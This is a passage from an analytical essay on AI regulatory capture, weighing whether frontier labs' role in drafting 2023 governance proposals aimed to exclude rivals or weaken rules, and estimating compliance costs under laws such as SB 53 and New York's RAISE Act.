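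Deciding what counts as a mechanism also takes a lot of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They then talked through every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable method, but another team might well have reached a total far from 249.

More basically, news stories record what companies say in public and miss most of what happens in private, such as a lab employee's comments on a draft paper. A story in which an executive warns that a law will harm innovation doesn't show that legislators listened, or that the executive was wrong. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it causes a bad outcome, so by their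 definition most of the 249 instances are attempts.

The study also cannot show which kind of capture is more common. None of the 27 mechanisms describes a company seeking strict laws to shut out its rivals. The closest two describe companies dictating standards through a consortium or a monopoly. Readers using this list could hardly have identified entry-barrier capture, even if the articles described it often.

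The study does show that arguments against regulation were common around these events and did not come only from companies. Eight articles included both the claim that regulation harms competitiveness and an example of a government adopting the industry's framing.

### How co-writing a paper could influence policy

Neither study examined the 2023 papers as a form of influence. The mechanisms that best fit co-authorship are agenda-setting and academic capture, which could work through the choice of risks and remedy and through the authors' standing.

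Anderljung and colleagues wrote about severe risks to public safety. A regulator created to deal with those risks would have little to do with copyright, discriminatory hiring software or police surveillance. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that law enforcement and military uses were already being ignored because attention was on text and image generation, and that developers disowned such uses when asked about them. If lab staff help decide which dangers the debate covers, legislators may never consider the ones they leave out.

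Focusing on severe risks was not obviously convenient for the labs, however. Severe risk is the main argument for requiring companies to get permission before they train a model, a requirement hardly anyone would propose to address copyright infringement. A company that wanted to avoid strict regulation would have done better to steer the discussion towards minor harms.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines whether industry framing reaches legislators, using six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the witnesses came from technology companies. Leach finds that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. Leach argues that these beliefs make any attempt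 to slow or limit AI look futile or unpatriotic.

In one of the examples, a claim lost its qualifications between two hearings. At the first, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said that a pause in development was not going to happen, although he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and two of the witnesses had signed a letter calling for a pause.

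Another example is less convincing. Leach quotes William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked up the phrase from that testimony. Both may have been repeating a common expression. It is easier to show that two people share a belief than to show that one got it from the other. The analysis also leaves out Altman's request for a licensing agency at the first hearing, which is hard to reconcile with an account of an industry arguing that nobody can restrain AI.

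The choice of remedy may matter more than the choice of risks. The paper by Shevlane and colleagues, most of whom worked at labs, centred its proposals on dangerous-capability evaluations. Once everyone accepts that tests should decide what happens to a model, they argue about which tests and thresholds to use, and there the labs have the most knowledge and the best access. A former congressional staffer told Wei that "it feels like you're just losing," and compared the experience to debating strategy with the military, which knows more of the relevant numbers and can always produce new ones.

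Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, give a more general account of how safety work can displace law. They start from a distinction the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 between two ways a company can reduce the burden of the law. It can avoid existing law, as file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright, or influence future law, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technical safety measures can also influence future law. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters set a controlled fire to stop an uncontrolled one.

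Their argument about evaluations concerns if-then commitments, in which a lab promises to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability. Like regulation, these commitments have a threshold, a measurement and a consequence, but the lab chooses all three. A legislator may conclude that a law would add little.

Companies describe the tests in two ways, and both support this conclusion because both leave the decision with the company. Anthropic's safety framework calls evaluations "strong evidence" of what a model can do. Yet in 2024, responding to California's bill SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The two statements are compatible, since a test can be good enough to guide a company's engineers and still too crude for deciding whether somebody has broken the law.

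Amodei may also have been right. The July paper had warned against premature rules too, and most of its authors did not work for labs. Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations fail to protect people, and they don't identify a legislature that abandoned a rule because labs were already running tests. Their closest example of a legal effect concerns open-source software. In 2021, Google asked the EU to exempt such software from the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts much open-source AI, though not high-risk systems. This sequence does not prove that Google's request caused the exemption.

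Labs can also gain influence less visibly, through academic standing. Lab staff co-wrote the July paper with academics and think-tank researchers. Readers who would discount a company's white paper may take such a document more seriously, while the academics gain access to people who know what the labs are building. Nobody has to change their mind for money, because, as the former staffer explained to Wei, a company can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs".

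That standing extends to research on regulatory capture. In their study of capture, Wei and colleagues welcome industry's participation partly because it can supply visibility and technical expertise, which they consider particularly important for regulators of AI. The claim is probably correct, but one of the two works they cite for it is the July paper, which lab staff co-wrote.

The seriousness of this objection depends on what the university and think tank authors would have proposed without lab staff. If they would have made the same proposals, the labs gave the paper prominence and information without changing its content. If lab staff talked them out of something stricter, the objection is more serious, but no published draft or account of the discussions shows that this happened.

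### What the July paper's defenders can reply

The paper's text is the best defence against the charge that it was meant to keep government away. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that self-regulation would be enough and described a supervisor that could punish companies. They wanted governments to address the harms AI was already causing as well as the severe risks they wrote about.

The July paper's lab authors also disagreed with much of the industry about what to regulate. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies were pushing for rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose models. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for this approach, which she called "precision regulation", at the first Senate hearing. The July paper rejected it as insufficient for general-purpose models. Howard, who thought the paper would hand power to the labs, was much closer to IBM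 on this point than its lab authors were.

These replies are a better defence of the authors than of the companies. Because the paper did not represent the views of its authors' employers, OpenAI could gain a reputation for taking regulation seriously, partly because its staff had written about fines and licences, without being obliged to support any bill that contained them. Calling for attention to present harms also doesn't guarantee that they will receive it if a legislature has time for only one AI law. None of these studies measures whether concern about catastrophe crowded out other concerns, so that part of the objection remains a plausible guess.

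### Telling the two kinds of capture apart

If a critic treats a lab's support for a strict law as proof of entry-barrier capture, and its opposition to the same law as proof of corrosive capture, nothing could refute the critic's theory. The two objections are useful only if they predict different behaviour, and for some laws they predict the same behaviour.

| Proposed policy | If labs want to exclude rivals | If labs want weak rules |
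|---|---|---|
| Licences for every developer of advanced models | Support | Oppose |
| Voluntary commitments only | Oppose, since newcomers can ignore them | Support |
| Strict duties for the largest developers alone | Oppose, since start-ups escape | Oppose |
| The labs' current practices made compulsory for all | Support | Support, if it prevents something stricter |

Public statements are a poor guide to a lab's position on regulation. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favour regulation of general-purpose AI in public are much less supportive in private. A lab's comments on a specific clause of a bill are more informative than its general support for regulation.

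The most natural test of a lab's motives, whether it supports a particular bill, can mislead. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, although it required only documentation and review from the largest companies building the most advanced models. The institute, which is critical of the industry's power, takes this as a sign that companies welcomed regulation only while it followed their lead. That may be right, but a lab might also have opposed the bill because it wanted rules that burdened start-ups, which this bill exempted, or simply because it thought the bill was badly drafted.

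Support for a law that copies what the labs already do is just as ambiguous. The former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, which would spare them new spending while forcing competitors to match them. Such a law could be too weak to change anything at the leading labs and still be expensive for everyone else.

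## The reply that regulators need the labs' expertise

Both objections treat the labs' knowledge as a source of power over government. People who defend the labs' involvement agree, but they argue that if legislators keep losing arguments because companies know more than they do, government needs to learn what the companies know, and it won't do so by refusing to work with them.

### What the labs knew in 2023

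A rule for frontier models has to fit the way companies build them, and in 2023 few people outside the labs had seen that work firsthand. Training a model can take several months, for example, and Anderljung and colleagues noted that developers commonly save a copy partway through to check its progress. Somebody who knows this can write a rule requiring tests for dangerous capabilities at that point, before further training makes them stronger, while somebody who doesn't would probably ask for one test at the end.

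Testing also takes skill. A model may fail to give instructions for making a weapon because it can't, or because the tester asked in the wrong way. The July paper called drawing out a new model's abilities something of an "art" and warned that shallow audits could give false assurance. A law that left audits to inspectors with no experience of such models might make the public less safe, because people would trust the results.

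A lab that runs its model on its own servers can also see what users ask for, whereas a regulator will mostly hear about misuse after it has done harm.

Defenders also argue, as the July paper does, that a regulator that knows much less than the industry is easier to capture and worse at enforcement. An official who cannot check a lab's claim about a safeguard must either believe it or reject it blindly, and believing it is usually easier. Excluding lab staff from the public debate would not fix this, because the companies would still know more and could explain things to officials in private, where nobody would correct them.

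The disagreement continued in April 2026, when Chalfant (2026) set out three people's views on how far AI companers should influence regulation in Semafor's *Debatable* column. One was Vivek Chilukuri, who runs the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Anderljung had also listed as an affiliation. He said that governments "often don't know what questions to ask or problems to solve". He thought that industry has distinct knowledge of models' emerging capabilities and of how well evaluations work, and that regulations that ignored this knowledge could cause harm. But he also thought that campaign finance and the movement of staff between government and industry had damaged the trust the two need to cooperate.

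Nathan Leamer argued that keeping AI developers at a distance "sets the table for ignorant policy". He directs Build American AI, a group affiliated with the pro-AI political fund Leading the Future, so he is not neutral about how much influence the industry should have.

Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, took the other side. He agreed that government should collect as much information from companies as it can, but said that AI companies "should be the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". None of the three wanted government to ignore the labs, but they disagreed about how much of the regulation the labs should write.

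### Warnings from the July paper's authors

Some of the July authors had made Hauser's point themselves. Their paper recommends that governments attract AI experts and plan for capture, and a footnote lists precautions such as cooling-off periods for officials who leave to work in the industry. They wrote that even a regulator with expertise could increase the power of incumbents, and that the people designing the rules should actively try to prevent this.

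In a January 2024 article for the website Lawfare, two of them, Anderljung and Korinek, anticipated that the extra burdens their proposals placed on the most advanced developers might concentrate the market. They therefore wanted both the subsidies that the July paper had suggested and antitrust action against abuses of market power.

Jess Whittlestone, one of the paper's six main contributors, worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. In its post *Paper launch*, published the same day as the paper, she wrote that industry figures were very prominent in the debate and had "a clear conflict of interest" in setting the terms of regulation. She wanted detailed input from academics and civil society before any government adopted an approach like licensing, which she said critics had reasonably called anti-competitive.

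Whittlestone nevertheless thought that some form of licensing for frontier development would probably be necessary. She also wanted competition rules, and liability for some harms even when a developer had met every licence condition, so that meeting them did not become a "tick box" exercise. Amodei's proposal of November 2026 has a similar liability provision.

Her post is also relevant to whether lab staff talked their co-authors out of something stricter. She worked for a think tank and went further on licensing than the paper, which left open whether licensing would ever be warranted. This is a small sign that support for licensing did not depend on the labs. The difference could also mean that the lab authors softened the text, or just that 24 people had to agree on a wording.

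She wanted independent experts to give their views before government chose a regulatory approach, and that order matters more than her candour. By then the July paper had already proposed an approach, with lab employees among its principal writers. Academics and civil society could still object, but they would be responding to a proposal that others had drafted.

### Complexity as a reason for suspicion

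Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that few writers have described the problem in detail. The online reference Longterm Wiki summarises Metcalf's reasons as the technology's complexity, the high stakes, and the concentration of power in a few large firms.

Chilukuri also starts from complexity, but he infers that officials need industry's help, while Metcalf urges caution because officials who need that help are easy to mislead. Both claims can be true, just as a patient who knows no medicine needs a doctor and is also easy to overcharge. The usual remedy is a second opinion, which a regulator would get from experts who can examine the same models but don't work for the company that made them.

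Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. This definition fits entry-barrier capture better than corrosive capture. Having no safety rules because of Metcalf's warning would reduce the risk of entry-barrier capture but increase the risk of corrosive capture.

### When industry makes the accusation

Some defenders of regulation think companies deliberately encourage that reading. They call the tactic "reverse regulatory capture", in which an industry that wants to avoid a rule warns that the rule would lead to regulatory capture. It works best on people who already distrust corporations. Voters who would ignore a company's complaints about its costs may listen if it says its larger rivals wrote the law. If the bill then fails, every company it would have covered avoids its requirements, including the ones those voters distrusted.

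During the British AI summit in November 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and added that even challengers to the leading companies were asking government to intervene. Those challengers would have had the least reason to ask if regulation only raised barriers to entry.

But answering the critics with reverse capture has the same defect as their accusation, because it attacks a motive without examining the rule. It also cannot explain everyone's worry about capture, since Whittlestone wanted a licensing regime and still warned about capture.

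One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what rules the accuser would accept instead. Howard proposed liability and disclosure rules for people who use AI, and legislators can compare those with licensing on their merits. A company that calls every proposal regulatory capture and never names one it would obey gives legislators much less reason to listen.

### Which proposals needed inside knowledge

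A lab engineer can supply facts about how testing works. But whether government should respond with a licence, a fine or nothing depends on law, on experience in other industries, and on how much risk the public will accept, and running a lab gives nobody special authority on those matters.

The 2023 proposals differ a good deal in how much they required from inside the labs.

| Proposal | What its drafters needed to know | Who could tell them in 2023 |
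|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | How to draw out a model's hidden abilities | Labs, and outside testers with access to models |
| Assessments during training | When developers save and examine partial copies | Mostly labs |
| Compute threshold | Roughly how much computation leading models use | Labs, though outsiders could estimate it |
| Reporting duties | How companies in other industries disclose information | Regulators and lawyers |
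| Fines and market bans | How financial supervisors punish offenders | Regulators and lawyers |
| Licences | How government licenses drugs, aircraft and pathogens | Regulators and lawyers |

The licensing proposal, which drew most of the accusations, required very little of the labs' expertise. The paper's precedents for licensing come from published American law, which can be understood without an engineer's help. Expertise is therefore a good reason for lab staff to have helped with the sections on testing, but a poor reason to give them a leading part in a paper that also recommended what government should do.

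However, it is hard to separate the facts from the choice of regulatory instrument. The case for licensing development as well as deployment rests partly on the fact that labs use new models internally before release, which a lab employee would know. But an employee could have described this practice to a committee, or to a group of independent authors, without helping to write the recommendation. The 35 people thanked for feedback in the July paper, including Howard, did roughly that.

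Companies can also be selective about the facts they share with legislators. To make this harder, Anderljung and Korinek suggested that for the riskiest systems, a company should have to present a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that its model does not pose unacceptable risks. The regulator would probe the argument, and the company could not release the model if the evidence was incomplete or unconvincing. Anderljung and Korinek put the burden of proof on the company because industry has far more technical expertise than the regulator.

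This approach uses the labs' superior knowledge to justify treating them more strictly, whereas Leamer uses it to justify giving them a larger role. It still requires officials who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

### What governments can now test for themselves

When Whittlestone wrote in 2023, the British government had just set up a Foundation Models Taskforce, which she hoped would bring experts together to develop tests. The taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute. The American equivalent, a unit of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

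CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. Members of Congress asking for more money wrote in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that Congress had given $1.85 billion to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body. CAISSI, which examines frontier models, therefore gets about half a percent of that money. A single billion-dollar training run, of the kind an economist described to Wei and colleagues, would cost as much as 100 years of CAISSI's current funding.

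The think tank IFP also counts a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which brings the total for the 2026 fiscal year to about $15 million. It estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Obernolte in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

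CAISSI has had problems with turnover as well as money. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and AP found that other staff had left too. The head of the parent institute was serving as CAISSI's acting director.

CAISI also stopped publishing its findings. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House officials Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about reports that someone had ordered this (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By October the news site The Information was reporting that the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre, and that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to them. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays the story, including a White House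 official's explanation that the move would fix coordination problems.

Some critics told AP that the centre's findings might now be altered or muted out of deference to the technology industry. Others thought that working more closely with the president could bring it more prominence and money. Nobody has shown that a company asked for the silence. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that it did not want to keep the government ignorant. But the centre cannot stop a release, so it does not threaten a lab much.

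Britain's larger budget does not solve the problem of access. American safety officials can buy a car, crash-test it and publish the results even if the manufacturer objects, but nobody can buy an AI model that its developer has not released. The British efforts that Whittlestone praised in 2023 relied on a pledge by three labs to provide "early access", and she wanted the government to work towards mandatory reporting and a power to audit.

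In the United States, labs still share models voluntarily. The White House finalised a framework for testing them in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check how early testers see a model or whether testers can examine it with its safeguards switched off.

Independent evaluators have the same difficulty with unreleased models, but they can build tests without a lab's help. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale made it through a partnership with CAISSI. The expertise came from within the industry, but not from the three labs.

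The reply is weaker than it was in 2023 in one respect, because more people outside the labs now know how to write a dangerous-capability evaluation. That makes it less necessary for lab staff to write the rules about these evaluations. The reply is about as strong as it was on access, because labs still control access to the models. But a government can require access without offering the companies a say in policy in return. It also needs the power to act on what it finds. Anderljung and Korinek pointed out in 2024 that it was unclear what the government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a dangerous model was about to go on sale without adequate safeguards.

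### Who brings evidence to regulators

If industry were the main source of knowledge about AI, one might expect its submissions to government to contain the most evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked this using comments to US federal agencies, which usually invite public comments on a proposed rule and must consider them. They gathered 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, excluding mass mailings and comments under two pages. They used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

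Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites.

The researchers had also wondered whether companies would fill their comments with citations to their own work. More than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 organisations produced 55 percent of these self-citations, and only 10 of the 38 were businesses. Universities' own work made up 40 percent of the research they cited, compared with 16 percent for businesses. These figures seem to contradict Tran and colleagues' statement in the discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research.

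These results count against one worry about capture, that companies overwhelm officials with technical material nobody else can match. They also count against Leamer's picture of a government that knows nothing without industry, since universities and civil society groups supplied plenty of published evidence.

Citation counts reveal little about the kind of knowledge this defence relies on. A lab's most useful information, such as an unpublished test result, has no publication to cite, so a comment full of it could score close to zero. The business category also covers every sort of company, so a bank commenting on lending software counts the same as OpenAI. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure whether the citations influenced anybody, and that companies have other ways to influence policy, including lobbying and testimony to Congress. Officials may also discuss a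 comment without changing the rule. In a study of 854 federal rules that Tran and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Where the positions part

Nearly everyone in this dispute thinks the government should ask the labs how frontier AI works before regulating it. They disagree about what the labs get in exchange, and much of that disagreement depends on facts that can be checked. Critics who fear entry barriers need to show that compliance would cost a lot for a newcomer the rules actually cover. They also need to show that the precedents they cite from other industries resemble AI, since supporting regulation may have protected incumbents much more in some markets than in others. Critics who fear weak rules would expect the labs to have lobbied against binding versions of what their staff recommended in 2023. Defenders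 would expect the labs to have adopted those measures themselves and kept to them even when it was expensive. If officials can get the labs' knowledge through institutions the labs don't control, the case for letting lab staff help choose the rules is much weaker.

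## Whether compliance costs would keep new developers out

Critics said that a small team could not afford compliance costs that Anthropic and OpenAI could. Whether that is true depends on how large the costs are and whether the rules would apply to a small team at all.

### Fixed and proportional costs

A fixed cost, such as a yearly audit, is the same for every developer, while a proportional cost, such as a fee of 1% of training spending, grows with the project. The hypothetical figures in the table show what each would add to the price of a training run.

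| Cost of training run | Fixed cost of $5 million | Same fixed cost, runs under $100 million exempt | Fee of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| $100 million | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

The developer with $10 million would probably give up without an exemption. An exemption would reduce its compliance costs to zero but shift the heaviest burden to a developer that has just reached the threshold. That developer would pay ten times the share that the leader pays, so a leader could gain by raising its rivals' costs. The threshold also discourages growth, because enlarging a $99 million training run to $101 million would cost $2 million in training and another $5 million in compliance.

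SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, originally set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recounts that critics objected because ever smaller developers would cross that threshold as computing got cheaper. Legislators then added a requirement that the computation cost at least $100 million.

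California's later law, SB 53, also uses revenue. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), its most significant duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's legislators agreed to replace the act's computing-cost test with the same revenue threshold. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

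A revenue threshold is much easier on newcomers than a compute threshold. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion and trains a frontier model but has sold almost nothing. It would escape the heavier duties until its sales passed $500 million, when a $5 million compliance bill would take at most 1% of its revenue. Until then, it would still have some duties in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. Most small AI companies only build applications on other developers' models, so they have no such duty.

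Fines can be fixed or proportional too. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows $3 million for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). SB 1047 would have set them at up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% after that, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, 10% is $100 million, so flat caps reduce the maximum fine far more for the largest developers than for small ones.

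### Published estimates

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the general-purpose model duties in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. The non-profit assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three months of internal testing, at San Francisco salaries, plus an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. It assumed longer testing for larger models. The itemised costs add up as follows.

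| Training computation | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

A hundredfold increase in computation raises the compliance bill by only about 70%, so the cost is close to fixed. The share paid by the developer in the top row is about 19 times that paid by the developer in the bottom row. The critics were therefore right that compliance weighs proportionally more on smaller developers, but even the larger share is small.

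The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and some of its assumptions made the shares smaller. It assumed that every developer buys its own chips and has a yearly payroll of €41 million, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. Leaving out the payroll would raise the share at 10^24 FLOP to about 4%, and renting chips would raise it further.

It also counted only work that companies were not already doing. For example, it assumed that every affected company already had a testing team, which the five testers would join. A newcomer without such a team would have to hire one, so the estimate fits an established lab better than a newcomer. The draft also called for "appropriate levels" of interpretability and corrigibility, roughly how well people can understand and correct a model, and nobody could say what this would cost. The final Act is worded differently, so these figures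 are only a rough guide to the law in force.

The US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring a very large computing cluster, would have had to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided those hours among 15 companies, the most the department expected the rule to cover, and got 333 hours each.

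Three trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also quotes a payments executive's guess that compliance would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even the upper figure is less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models how many hours a frontier company would need to comply with New York's law. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These guesses are weak evidence, and they were based on the June 2025 bill, which still required regular outside audits. But Rinehart opposed the bill and had no obvious reason to want a low number. At $395 an hour, the highest contractor rate in his earlier article,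 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million, not counting an auditor's fee.

There seem to be no comparable estimates for SB 53 or for Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups with the California and New York laws. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's expenses, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. SB 53 should cost developers less than the bill Rinehart priced because it doesn't require annual outside audits.

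Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A developer that can raise that much will not abandon the project over $1 million or $2 million in compliance costs, and probably not over several times that. The compliance estimates would have to be about 50 times too low before cost alone would keep a company out.

### How many developers the thresholds cover

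Few companies have crossed the thresholds in the American laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. The Commerce Department thought between zero and 15 companies would have to report under its proposed rule, and called all of them "well-resourced".

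Brookings also states that no current model meets SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would mean the law covers nobody. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts two models above that threshold and about 30 above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Both counts are likely to rise quickly. As recently as July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), only one model available in the EU had officially crossed the EU's line, although researchers believed that several others had. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above that line by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, projects over 200 above 10^26 by 2030. (One company can train many models, so the number of developers will be smaller.)

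As computation gets cheaper, a compute threshold set for the leading developers of 2023 will cover many followers with smaller budgets a few years later. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold tied to the largest training run so far would keep covering 14 to 16 models a year. If a law has neither such a link nor a revenue test, the entry-barrier objection to it gets stronger every year it remains unchanged.

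Some challengers could also approach the frontier while staying below the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. This helps entrants, but it also means that a dangerous model might escape the rule.

### How close the followers are

The best evidence on entry comes from open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the most capable of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

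How far open models lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, updated in October 2026, puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which matter more to a safety regulator than the general index does. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, which is uncertain, its four-month lag would be closer to eight. The newsletter Interconnects cautions that the index uses simple, standardised test setups, while companies train their models to work inside products such as Claude Code.

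Customers could now use the followers' models as substitutes, and may have started to. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. By contrast, they thought nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025.

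A handful of developers can follow the leaders within months, but this doesn't show that a new company can. Meta and other large firms have published open weights. Z.ai, which makes GLM, is Chinese, so an American licensing law might reach its US sales but not its training runs.

Chips are a much larger obstacle for a new company than compliance costs, whichever estimate is used. In The Future Society's figures, processors make up about two-thirds of the investment at 10^26 FLOP, and the total is about 1,400 times the compliance cost. Its researchers also noted that developers often have to buy their own cluster because cloud providers lack one large enough to rent out. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, and that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

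The need for capital and chips has therefore already excluded nearly everyone whom compliance costs might exclude, much as the economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues argued. But a licensing requirement could impose non-financial burdens even on a challenger with a billion dollars.

### What a cheap licence could still cost

Because followers are only months behind the leading developers, a long wait for approval could decide who gets the customers. The effect largely depends on whether all developers wait equally long. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and a challenger matches it in May. If approval takes three months for both, they release in April and August, still four months apart. If the regulator knows the leader's procedures well and approves its model in one month, but takes six months to approve the challenger's, they release in February and November, nine months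 apart. By November, the leader may have a better model on sale.

Even if every lab waits equally long for approval, the wait favours a lab that already has models on sale. If a newcomer with no approved product spends $10 million a month on staff and computers, a six-month wait costs it $60 million, twelve times the $5 million in the hypothetical table.

A delay before release could also hurt the leading labs. If American regulators delayed the release of every new model by four months while foreign developers published their weights immediately, the best open model could be about as good as the newest American product on sale. A lab hoping to profit from licensing would therefore want the rule to cover foreign models too, but it could not count on that because users can download weights from abroad.

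Developers also face the risk that a regulator will reject a finished model. If the model cost $1 billion to train and investors think it has a 10% chance of being rejected, they face an expected loss of $100 million on top of the cost of safety tests. They may judge that risk to be lower for a lab that has already won approval several times, and charge a newcomer more for capital.

Liability has a less predictable effect on new developers. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek damages from a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to a catastrophe. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A rich company could lose more under such duties, because a start-up can lose no more than it has. But a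 start-up has fewer lawyers to work out what "unreasonable" means, and its customers may demand insurance that it can't easily buy.

Vague standards make that problem worse. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended that governments start with broad principles and move towards specific rules as they learn more, because early rules would soon be out of date. Their advice assumed, among other things, that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and they conceded that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if that is wrong. OpenAI and Google surely can handle it, but a company training its first frontier model is less likely to.

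Finally, a licence could stop developers from publishing a model's weights. Publishing them can help a newcomer enter the market, since outsiders will test, adapt and recommend a model they can download. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers keep monitoring a model after release and update its safeguards when new dangers emerge. If this became a licence condition, no subsidy would help a developer that publishes its weights to meet it, since published weights cannot be recalled.

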